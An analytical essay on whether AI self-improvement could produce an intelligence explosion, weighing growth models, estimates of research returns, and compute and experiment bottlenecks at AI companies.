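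The elasticity may change. *GATE* (2025), a detailed model of AI automation, uses a single constant for how easily AI and human labour can replace each other, but says the real relationship is probably more complex and changes over time. An AI that can only write code needs a human manager. If a later AI can also manage, the human manager is no longer a separate input, and an elasticity measured when the work needed both no longer applies. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another growth model, in which a singularity is possible despite bottlenecks if automation spreads across tasks fast enough.

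Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of AI development more than others, and they show how this could cause a temporary "growth spurt". Suppose that training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI improves that process until it needs almost no computing power, total efficiency roughly doubles and then stops improving. Someone who saw only the first months might expect an explosion. The later stall might look permanent, although progress could resume if AI learned to improve the other process.

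### How the popular argument differs

Like the economists' models, Verdon's remark that people can build only so many nuclear reactors relies on the idea that AI needs complementary inputs and becomes less useful when they run short. The economists have to say how much less useful, using an elasticity. A popular argument that mentions reactors without giving an elasticity doesn't distinguish between AI that doubles the speed of research and AI that multiplies it by 500.

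Popular arguments also tend to treat whatever is scarce today as permanently scarce. In *Why AI Won't Cause Unemployment* (2023), Marc Andreessen used a version of Baumol's argument. He argued that regulation keeps technology out of industries such as education and health care, whose prices keep rising while televisions and software get cheaper. As those industries grow as a share of the economy, he argued, less of it is left for AI to disrupt. That may describe the present well, but it depends on governments never relaxing the rules, and Andreessen himself campaigns for them to do so.

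The argument must still show that bottlenecks would prevent an explosion, not just slow growth. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* brought the work of Aghion and colleagues to general readers and kept their qualification that bottlenecks "can" prevent explosive growth. Looser versions can easily turn this into a claim that bottlenecks will prevent it. In Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation, weak links slow growth for decades, but growth still explodes once machines have taken over the last of them. Weak links prevent an explosion in that simulation only if some essential tasks always need people.

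Nordhaus doubted that a singularity was near, but not because of physical limits. He considered the objection that energy and the second law of thermodynamics would prevent one, and replied that producers can sharply reduce the resources they need. As an example, he noted that ENIAC, an early computer, used about ten trillion times as much energy per calculation as a modern desktop machine.

A weakness of the formal models is that they apply an elasticity measured over small changes to changes of a thousandfold or more, which nobody has observed. But their assumptions are explicit, so a critic can change a number and see how the forecast changes. That makes them more useful than the popular argument, even when their forecasts are wrong.

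### Mechanize's case for explosive growth

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu want AI to automate the whole economy, and they also make the formal version of the bottleneck argument. They helped build GATE while working at Epoch AI, and founded Mechanize with Matthew Barnett in 2025. The company builds simulated workplaces where AI can learn to do jobs, and its stated goal is to automate all work.

The review *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) considers whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast. The main reason to think it could is that companies can manufacture AI workers. Doubling an economy's income doesn't double its human population. But an economy that spends its income on AI workers as well as machines and buildings could double all of them, which would roughly double output. The larger economy would also do more research, so output would more than double,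 and the next doubling would take less time.

Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections, including regulation and bottlenecks in production, and judged that most were unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence in it was unwarranted. Land and raw materials are the obvious difficulty, because doubling the number of AI workers does not double the supply of either.

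They are much more doubtful about an explosion that starts with software alone. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, they compared the term "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but so did changes in farming, trade, finance and law, and none would have achieved as much without the others. They expect AI to follow the same pattern, with better reasoning as one input among many. Clever AI researchers would still need more computing power, more data and experience of how their systems perform in the world.

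Erdil and Barnett developed this view in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They argued that formal research contributes less to economic growth than people tend to assume, and that AI that could do all of a researcher's work could also do most other jobs. On this account, AI will spread through the economy before or while it takes over research, and the new wealth will pay for the chips and data that further progress needs.

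Mechanize has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since it sells tools for broad automation. The argument is still much stronger than the claim that a scarce input prevents an explosion, because it explains where more of that input would come from. But it gives little reason to hope that bottlenecks will keep change gradual. The world economy has been growing by about 3% a year, and at ten times that rate it would double in less than three years.

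Their case against a software explosion is weaker. The Industrial Revolution involved the whole economy, but an AI company needs far fewer inputs and already owns many of them. Research may also contribute little to today's growth partly because good researchers are scarce, and AI would change that. If computing power and cognitive labour are good substitutes in AI research, software could improve rapidly while the rest of the economy still lacked robots.

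## Whether self-improvement gives steady, accelerating or unbounded growth

Verdon expects growth to be rapid but steady. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2023, he said he expected "just one big exponential" rather than a "hyperbolic singularity", in which growth reaches infinity at a finite date. He also doubted a fast takeoff. He reasoned that successful AI research adds value to society, which then puts more people, resources and intelligence into the research. He compared the process to Moore's law.

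An exponential can be slow or extremely fast, so Verdon's claim about the shape of the curve leaves its speed open.

### Three shapes of growth

A quantity grows exponentially if it rises by the same percentage in every period, so that each doubling takes as long as the one before. The amount it gains is always proportional to its size:

dA/dt = kA, which gives A(t) = A₀ · e^(kt).

Thorstad shows how much the growth rate k matters. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2% a year, but 20 years with a doubling every two years.

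Growth is faster than exponential if the percentage growth rate keeps rising. Suppose an AI's abilities grow by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second and 30% in the third. If the pattern continued, doublings would take less and less time, but its abilities would still be finite on any date.

Singular growth does reach infinity at a finite date. The simplest case is the hyperbola

A(t) = A₀ / (1 − t/T),

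where T is the time until the singularity. If T is ten years, A doubles in five years, reaches ten times its starting value after nine, and a hundred times after 9.9. Thorstad describes a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

Thorstad also cites a famous model from 1960 that predicted an infinite human population by 2026. That year is almost over, and in 2019 the United Nations expected the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. People who apply such models to AI seldom expect literally infinite growth, but they think a hyperbola could describe part of the growth better than an exponential does, until some limit slows it.

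Verdon is right that the speed of light prevents a civilisation from growing to infinity in a finite time, but it also prevents endless exponential growth. The region a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time, and every exponential eventually overtakes a cube. Later in the same interview, Verdon suggested that growth would approach a "diagonal" line, which would mean adding a fixed amount each year and growing much more slowly than an exponential. For the next few decades, the speed of light is no reason to prefer one of these curves to another, because none of them has to come near a cosmic limit in that time.

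### When growth accelerates

Suppose AI does all the research, running on a fixed stock of chips. If its software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The research done each month is therefore proportional to software efficiency, A.

Let E be all the research effort so far. The returns to research effort, r, are the number of times A doubles whenever E doubles. In symbols,

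A ∝ E^r and dE/dt ∝ A, so dE/dt ∝ E^r.

For A to double, E has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but there are twice as many AI researchers to do it. The time it takes changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2.

If r is 0.5, each doubling needs four times as much research as the last. The number of researchers has only doubled, so the work takes twice as long and progress slows. If r is 1, the research needed and the number of researchers both double, so every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. If r is 2, each doubling needs only 41% more research than the last and takes about 29% less time. Growth accelerates whenever r is above 1, and in this simple model it reaches infinity in a finite time.

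Once AI does all the research, Verdon's exponential therefore requires r to be exactly 1, which would be a coincidence. The extra money and people he cites make steady growth even harder to guarantee. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson and Halperin) models an economy in which higher output pays for more research, much as he describes. Growth becomes explosive if this economic feedback loop and the technological one are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In one simulation, where AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, a singularity follows within six years.

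### Infinitely many doublings in five years

Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes 12 months and each later one takes 20% less time than the last. This corresponds to an r of about 1.47. All the doublings together take

12 + 9.6 + 7.68 + … = 12 / (1 − 0.8) = 60 months.

Software would be a thousand times as efficient after about 54 months and a million times after 59. The twentieth doubling would take about five days, and the fiftieth less than ten minutes.

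The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a similar process in 1985. If AIs that do research double the speed of computers, they also double their own speed and need only half as long for the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one and the third takes six months, so the series ends in a singularity after four years.

No one knows how to train and test a new model in ten minutes, so the table includes a minimum time for each turn of the loop. Each turn doubles efficiency. The first again takes 12 months, and each later turn takes 20% less time than the last until it reaches the minimum.

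| Shortest possible turn | Efficiency after 60 months | Growth in each later year |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 32 times the start | 2-fold |
| 3 months | About 2,000 times | 16-fold |
| 1 month | About 66,000 times | About 4,000-fold |
| No minimum | Infinite | None to measure |

Any minimum time removes the singularity, but growth can still be enormous. With a one-month minimum, software would take about seven years to improve by the full 12 orders of magnitude that Forethought allows. With a three-month minimum, which matches Forethought's estimate of how long a new leading model takes to train, each year after the fifth would still bring as much progress as four years at the original pace.

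### The neglected middle

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Forethought, August 2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, generalizes this example. It shows that a singularity occurs only if the AI can improve without limit and the generation times (how long each turn of the loop takes) add up to a finite total.

The second requirement is strict. If the first turn takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit, so there is no singularity. If each turn takes half as long as the one before, the total time is two years. Even an AI that gained just one unit of ability per turn would then reach infinite ability within two years, because it would complete infinitely many turns.

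If each generation of an AI takes a fixed time, the AI's ability is finite on every date, however large the improvement per generation. Suppose its ability starts at 2, and each generation adds the square of the current level. Four generations take it to 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. If a generation takes three months, all this happens in a year, and the growth is far faster than exponential.

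The usual equations give accelerating growth without a singularity only for a narrow range of formulas, such as dA/dt proportional to A · log A. If dA/dt is proportional to A, growth is exponential, and if it is proportional to A^1.01, there is already a singularity. Ord finds that accelerating growth without a singularity becomes the default once the model allows for the time each round of self-improvement takes.

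The shortest possible round of self-improvement depends on what the AI is improving. Ord's examples range from decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology, through months for better ways to train a model, to seconds for the surrounding software that helps a model carry out tasks. The fastest loops probably run out of improvements soon if the model itself stays the same. Ord suggests governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, meaning how long each round takes. That seems sensible, since a fall from three months to one would matter a great deal even if nobody expected a singularity.

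### Tasks that only people can do

The simple derivation of r assumes that AI does all the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks what happens while people still do some of it. The standard model assumes that enough weak researchers can equal one excellent researcher. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

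Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research AI can do per unit of computing power on tasks it can already perform. Capability is the share of research tasks it can perform at all. Progress in efficiency alone leaves people as the bottleneck on the tasks AI cannot yet perform, while progress in capability alone spreads the same computing power over more tasks without adding any AI researchers. An explosion needs returns above 1 on both.

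How much AI can raise research output depends heavily on the share of tasks left to people. Tadepalli sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.61. If people still had to do half the tasks, even unlimited AI labour on the other half could raise output only about sixfold. If they had to do a tenth, the maximum would be about 370-fold. In the model, people always keep some tasks, but an explosion can still happen if their share shrinks fast enough.

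Tadepalli estimates how fast it shrinks from measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. METR tracks the length of tasks, measured by how long they take people, that AI completes with a 50% success rate. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli assumes that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that people still do, and attributes a little under half of the trend to better software. The resulting capability returns are 3.45, well above 1.

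The efficiency returns are only 1.07. When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both kinds of returns exceeded 1 in 49% of cases, and efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion. But the result suggests that the tasks people still do may be less of an obstacle than slow progress in making AI cheaper to run, if success on METR's tasks carries over to real research.

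### How well anyone knows r

Tadepalli compares the efficiency returns with published estimates of r from several fields. The figures in the last column of the table apply if r stays constant and the first doubling takes a year.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Years until software is 1,000 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 21 |
| Running AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 8.2 |
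| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 6.3 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 5.7 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 3.5 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models excludes values below it. The data behind these estimates are weak. Tadepalli's figure of 1.07 is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff, and the growth rate of efficiency is very uncertain. One estimate of efficiency gains is about 3.2-fold a year, while another, which excludes improvements that depend on model size, is only about 9% a year. Used alone, the first would give an r of about 1.4 and the second an r of 0.1.

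The periods don't match either, because Tadepalli measures staff growth mainly since late 2022, while the main efficiency figures run from April 2024 to November 2025. Staff numbers also leave out other help researchers had, such as more computing power for experiments. If that help contributed to the efficiency gains, the true r is lower than the estimate.

The estimates also depend on whether running more copies of an AI is like hiring more researchers. In a forum discussion of Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), *Rebooting the singularity*, a reply to Thorstad and other sceptics, a commenter objected that each new researcher brings different ideas and training, while copies of an AI are identical. Kirk-Giannini replied that copies of a talented engineer could retrain and develop new ideas, whereas a company that keeps hiring people eventually has to accept weaker candidates. The commenter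 answered that the copies would still share blind spots, so a large company staffed only by them would suffer from groupthink. Both effects seem real. Companies could give the copies different training and assignments, but there is little evidence on how much that would help.

Even a precise value of r would not determine how fast AI improves, because the starting speed matters too. With the chess estimate of 0.83, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 15% longer than the last. But if AI took over research and the first doubling took a month instead of a year, software would become a thousand times as efficient in about 21 months. An r below 1 rules out endless acceleration, but it allows large gains before progress becomes slow.

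### Thorstad's case that research gets harder

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where each catch takes longer than the last. After adjusting for inflation, a billion dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same decline, because it comes from the problems themselves, regardless of who works on them.

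These examples show that research gets harder, but r already includes that effect. For example, if the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times from 1971 to 2014. Research productivity fell eighteenfold over that period, so companies needed about eighteen times as much research effort to keep that pace, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore came with about five doublings of transistors, so r was about 5, far above the threshold for acceleration.

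Moore's law stayed roughly exponential because better chips did not automatically produce more chip researchers. If AI had done the research and the number of AI researchers had grown with computing power, the doublings could have kept accelerating, at least until factories limited them. The comparison with Moore's law therefore gives Verdon little support. It is also weak evidence for an intelligence explosion, since the gains needed huge investments in factories as well as research, and Thorstad notes that many forecasters expect the trend to end this decade.

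Thorstad's objection to short-term evidence is harder to answer. David Chalmers argued that greater intelligence leads to proportionately greater ability to design intelligent systems, and cited Alan Turing, whose abilities led to the computer. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the start of the field, when easy discoveries were plentiful, so it cannot show that the relationship holds through many rounds of self-improvement. An r measured over a few years has the same limitation, because r may later fall below 1 as researchers use up the best ideas. Ord agrees that measurements over a limited range cannot confirm that growth will become singular, but adds that they cannot rule it out either.

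Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. In chess and Go, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in Elo ratings, which measure playing strength. Ord's discussion of measurement weakens this example. Elo is logarithmic, so a steady rise in rating means an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither Elo ratings nor those odds are obviously the right measure of intelligence. Estimates of r avoid this problem by measuring how much computing power a given level of performance requires, so they describe AI workers that need less computing power better than they describe smarter ones.

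Thorstad concludes that sustained acceleration over many orders of magnitude is an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence. It is fair to demand such evidence from anyone who predicts infinite intelligence in 18 months, and the estimates of r are not strong enough. But Thorstad accepts that diminishing returns may not greatly threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Ten doublings of software efficiency might be within that range, and they would let a company run a thousand times as many AI researchers on the same chips.

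Kirk-Giannini and Davidson distinguish a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly judges the most extreme takeoffs highly improbable but considers it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI's abilities in ways that matter for safety.

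### An exponential at machine speed

Ord describes how an intelligence explosion might begin and end with exponential growth. At first, human researchers set the pace. As AI takes over more of their work, each generation takes less time and growth accelerates. Eventually the generation time can't get any shorter, and if each generation still multiplies the AI's ability by the same factor, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate. Growth levels off only when the AI approaches some ceiling.

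Verdon could therefore be right that there will be no hyperbolic singularity, and an intelligence explosion could still happen. Suppose human researchers double software efficiency once a year, and AI researchers settle at one doubling a month. Growth is exponential both before and after the change, but each year after it brings twelve years of progress at the human pace. The transition could look much like a singularity to outside observers.

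The speed of the second exponential also affects how large a gap can open between competing developers, the danger that worries Verdon most. If software efficiency doubles once a year, a developer three months behind has about 84% of the leader's efficiency. If it doubles once a month, the same developer has only an eighth.

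## Computing power for experiments in AI research

If better software lets a company run a thousand times as many AI researchers on the same chips, those researchers will also need chips to test their ideas. People who doubt a software explosion often expect it to stall because the extra researchers bring no extra computing power for experiments.

Experimental compute, the computing power used to test research ideas, is the most contested of the bottlenecks. An explosion through software alone needs no new chips, which is the main reason to think it could be sudden, but it also cannot relieve a shortage of them. Researchers would have to learn more from the tests they could run, and the two sides disagree about how much more. The first attempt to measure this from company data produced two opposite answers.

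### How an AI company divides its chips

An AI company uses some of its chips to serve customers and some to train the models it will release. Others run experiments, in which researchers train a model, often a small one, to see whether a new algorithm or mix of data helps. A growing number run AI agents that work for the company's own staff. An automated researcher would need chips for its own computation and for its experiments.

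In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) give an example of how a company might divide its computing power: 64% for making AI more capable, 19% for customers, 4% for safeguards against misuse, 4% for other research, and 7% idle. The figures are only an example because companies don't publish such breakdowns. Larsen and Dean write for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects an intelligence explosion, and they want companies to disclose the real numbers and let auditors check them.

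Experiments probably use far more computing power than the training of finished models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI that final training runs took 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and experiments took the other 90%. The estimate defines experiments broadly, as training that did not directly shape a public product. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar. Nobody outside the companies knows how much compute goes to running AI researchers, but OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

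More efficient AI researchers would leave more chips free for experiments, but the gain is limited. Suppose AI researchers and their experiments each use half of a company's research chips. Even if better software cut the researchers' chip use to almost nothing, the company could at most double its experimental compute.

### Whitfill and Wu's model

Whitfill and Wu start from a formula for progress in algorithms:

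dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ.

A is algorithmic efficiency, K is research compute, and L is cognitive labour. F combines K and L into research effort, with elasticity of substitution σ. θ sets the overall pace. If φ is below 1, each further percentage improvement is harder to find than the last. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for effort wasted when many researchers work at the same time.

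Whitfill and Wu then suppose that someone invents an AI as good as a human researcher. If one copy initially needs an amount of compute c, a company with K_inf of compute for running AI can run

A · K_inf / c

copies. Better algorithms therefore increase L, while K stays where it was. Whether progress accelerates without limit depends on σ. In the table, γ is the weight of compute in research.

| Elasticity between compute and labour | Condition for an explosion |
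|---|---|
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
| Below 1 | φ > 1 |

If the elasticity is above 1, the usual condition for an explosion applies: r, the returns to research effort, must exceed 1. If the elasticity is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so progress could keep accelerating only if φ were above 1. But with φ above 1, a fixed team of human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

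### Two estimates from the same companies

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how companies responded to prices. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. If a company minimises its costs, its research compute per employee should follow

ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant,

where H is the number of employees, w is the average wage and p is the price of compute.

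Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year. Headcounts came from the database PitchBook, training compute from Epoch AI, and compute prices from the rates cloud providers charge for GPUs. Wages came from financial statements where these existed and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites. They assumed that AI did none of the research before 2025.

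The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers was 2.58. On this estimate, each can easily replace the other, so a shortage of compute need not prevent an intelligence explosion.

They then changed one assumption. Leading models have been getting larger, so researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. In the revised model, the input that matters is the number of experiments a company can run at close to full size:

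E = x · K / K_train.

K_train is the compute used to train the company's leading models, and x measures how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If K and K_train are equal, a company can run one full-size experiment. If tests at a thousandth of full size are just as informative, it can run a thousand of them with the same compute. This time the estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

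The answer differs between the two models because one uses the price of raw computing power and the other uses the price of a full-size experiment. Suppose the price of an arithmetic operation falls tenfold, while a leading AI model comes to need a hundred times as many operations. A full-size experiment then costs ten times as much. Over the years in the data, computing power took a growing share of companies' spending. If computing power was getting cheaper, this suggests that companies were using it to replace people, whereas if experiments were getting more expensive, it suggests that companies could not manage without them.

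| Data or method | Elasticity with raw compute | Elasticity with near-full-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for bias | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar. That is true of the right-hand column, but the 0.89 estimate is below 1, and any value below 1 means that fixed compute rules out endless acceleration. A large speedup would still be possible. With equal weights on compute and labour, the formula for the maximum gain caps it at about 325 times the original research effort.

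The data on research compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI that year implies that experiments used about nine times as much compute as final training. The two figures use different definitions, but a 27-fold gap shows that outsiders know little about how much compute AI companies use for research.

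An error in the ratio would not affect the estimates if it were the same every year, because the method uses only changes. If the ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the one for near-full-size experiments could be badly wrong. A constant ratio implies that the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changed. That estimate then depends on whether companies training at a given scale employed fewer people when labour became more expensive. They didn't, but this is weak evidence that researchers are irreplaceable, because a young company with plenty of investors' money may hire more people and raise their pay at the same time.

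Neither estimate should carry much weight. The raw-compute version has better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result, and doing so changed it completely. Together, the estimates show that the answer depends on how large an experiment has to be. Whitfill and Wu treat x as fixed, which assumes that AI is no better than people at learning from small tests. If AI could increase x, it could run more useful experiments on the same chips.

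### Labour, compute and data as separate bottlenecks

Both authors later joined Cunningham's team for *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which lists experimental compute among several possible bottlenecks. The need for human labour could hold research back if AI lacks "taste", the judgement to choose promising problems. The compute needed to run AI researchers and train the improved models could also limit progress, as could a shortage of data.

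*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that when AI does 95% of a process, the remaining 5% can limit its speed, whether it is creativity or bureaucracy. Research could still become up to 20 times as fast. The essay also doubts that AI that is good at extending existing methods will be equally good at inventing new ones, though it expects people and AI together to invent them over the coming decade.

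Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most apparent progress in algorithms comes from better data. Filtering out poor text probably gives a one-time boost. AI may be able to keep producing data for later stages of training, such as practice problems with answers that a computer can check. If so, data would limit coding and mathematics much less than work that is hard to check.

Instead of guessing an elasticity for each input, the team asks whether the whole loop is currently strong enough to accelerate without extra people or chips. It is if

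(return to research) × (extra research effort per unit of capability) × (capability gained from better algorithms) > 1.

They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and estimate the last term at about 6.5. The middle term must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7 on the index, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

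To estimate the actual figure, the team used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive. The index had risen 16 points since Anthropic launched its coding agent in early 2025, so the fourfold gain works out to about 9% per point, compounded. The team thinks even this is too high, because engineers probably overestimated the benefit and engineering is only part of research. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger.

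The calculation is too uncertain to rule out that the loop is close to sustaining itself. Ho, Denain and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. With that figure and the other inputs unchanged, the return to research rises from 1 to about 1.6, and the threshold falls to between 9% and 10%. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate, tenfold a year, which would put the threshold below 8%. But spending on AI agents has recently grown so fast that research inputs may be more than tripling, which would raise the threshold again.

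### Getting more out of each experiment

People who expect an intelligence explosion reply that better researchers would waste fewer experiments. Suppose one idea in ten works, and bugs ruin a third of experimental runs. An AI that picked working ideas twice as often, prevented the bugs and stopped hopeless runs halfway through might learn roughly five times as much from the same chips.

There is some evidence that AI can make good decisions about AI research. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic compared its models' decisions with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released the year before. The evidence on debugging is less encouraging, because leading models still solved few complex problems in the companies' own tests.

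These savings are also limited. If one idea in ten works, even perfect judgement can only make experiments ten times as productive, and preventing bugs can save only the compute that bugs would have wasted. Smaller experiments could save much more. Testing ideas with a thousandth of the compute would allow a thousand times as many experiments, provided the results still hold at full size.

Past research suggests many useful ideas did not need enormous experiments. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations used to train two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He estimated how much computing power researchers used to develop each one, and concluded that limits on compute alone would be unlikely to slow innovation dramatically.

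He also found that among innovations that took significant resources, the compute required had doubled every year. This wouldn't matter much while companies' chip supplies more than double each year, but in a software explosion the supply would be almost fixed. If the requirement doubles with each year's worth of research progress, fitting ten years of progress into one would multiply it by about a thousand. If it grew only because companies had more chips to spare, it might not rise at all during a software explosion.

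An experiment by METR found a different obstacle. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, on a budget that covered both running the agents and testing their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but almost stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars. People kept finding improvements, at a cost of roughly $2,500 in labour for each 1% of extra speed. The agents had apparently run out of good ideas, so more computing power for experiments would probably not have helped them much, though this result comes from a single run on one narrow task.

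### Algorithms that work best at large scale

Small experiments are less useful if the best algorithms show their advantage only in large models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses research that compared the transformer with an older design, the LSTM. To match the transformer's performance, the LSTM needed roughly 6 times as much compute at a training scale of about 10^15 operations, and 28 times as much at 10^17. The researchers extrapolated that it would have needed 91 times as much at the scale of the first transformers in 2017.

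Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme example to show how this could stop a software explosion. Let capability be

C = min(A, T) · T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 achieves nothing until the company has more chips. An AI could invent brilliant algorithms and have no way to benefit from them.

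The actual evidence is less extreme. A researcher who compared the two designs at the smallest scale would still have found the transformer better, but would have underestimated by how much. Small tests are more misleading when a good idea shows no benefit at small scale, or when a bad one looks good there but fails at larger scale. Companies have to repeat promising tests at larger scales to guard against such mistakes.

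DeepSeek-V3 provides evidence for both sides. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the model's final training run took about 2.8 million GPU-hours, compared with 30.8 million on more powerful chips for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. Better algorithms made up for some of the chips that US export controls kept from DeepSeek. But the most helpful innovations work best at scale, and the GPU-hour count excludes the experiments that came before the final run.

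Writing for Forethought, Davidson (2026) accepts in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that they do, because they inflate estimates of r, but he thinks the effect is probably small. In his invented example, a company trains one model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The older algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the second model, so the new ones seem about 3.3 times as efficient. But some of that gain appears only because the second training run was larger. At the 2025 scale, the new algorithms might be 2.5 times as efficient.

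In that example, the correction lowers r by about a quarter. The central estimate for language models, 1.89, would stay well above 1. But an r of 1.2, like one of the estimates for computer vision, would fall to about 0.9, and progress would slow down instead of accelerating. Davidson's numbers are only illustrative, but the central estimates are close enough to 1 that even a modest correction could determine whether progress accelerates. He asks AI companies to publish the measurements that would settle the question.

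Researchers may also have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected to have more chips each year. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers with a fixed supply of chips might look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as academics with few chips already do. This is plausible, but nobody has seen a leading company try it for long.

A late bottleneck would still allow a large jump in capability. In one scenario that Forethought considers fairly plausible, a rapid software explosion slows after about three orders of magnitude, and slower explosions involving more and better chips follow.

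### How much a cap on compute would delay an explosion

The AI Futures Project treats compute as a serious limit but still expects an intelligence explosion soon. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), all the authors judged that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately and greatly slowed development. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company.

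Larsen and Dean propose that companies limit the share of their compute that goes to making AI more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. For a company that uses 64%, as in their example, the cap would remove more than three-quarters of the compute for this work. If research slowed in proportion, a year's work would take more than four years. A delay of only one year suggests that they expect researchers to make up for much of the loss, unless they think the explosion is only a few months away. The estimate comes from a forecast, not an experiment, but it shows that someone can expect an explosion and still think that compute affects its timing.

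### Code and experiments at OpenAI

AI companies began to publish more about their own research in 2026. The best test of whether computing power limits that research would be to give some teams more AI help and others more chips, then compare their progress, but no company has published such a test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that AI's research abilities are also becoming harder to measure.

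OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes compute as a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. By mid-August, AI agents were putting in 3.1 working days for every day the research staff worked. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. AI help could explain the increase, but so could compute, equally well, because the company had much more of it than in 2025.

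That August, security problems led OpenAI to restrict work on a model called Astra, and the number of GPUs assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved about 85% of the freed GPUs to other models, so they evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting. This is good evidence that experimental compute was scarce at OpenAI, but it doesn't show how much more compute would speed up research, since the waiting experiments may have been less valuable.

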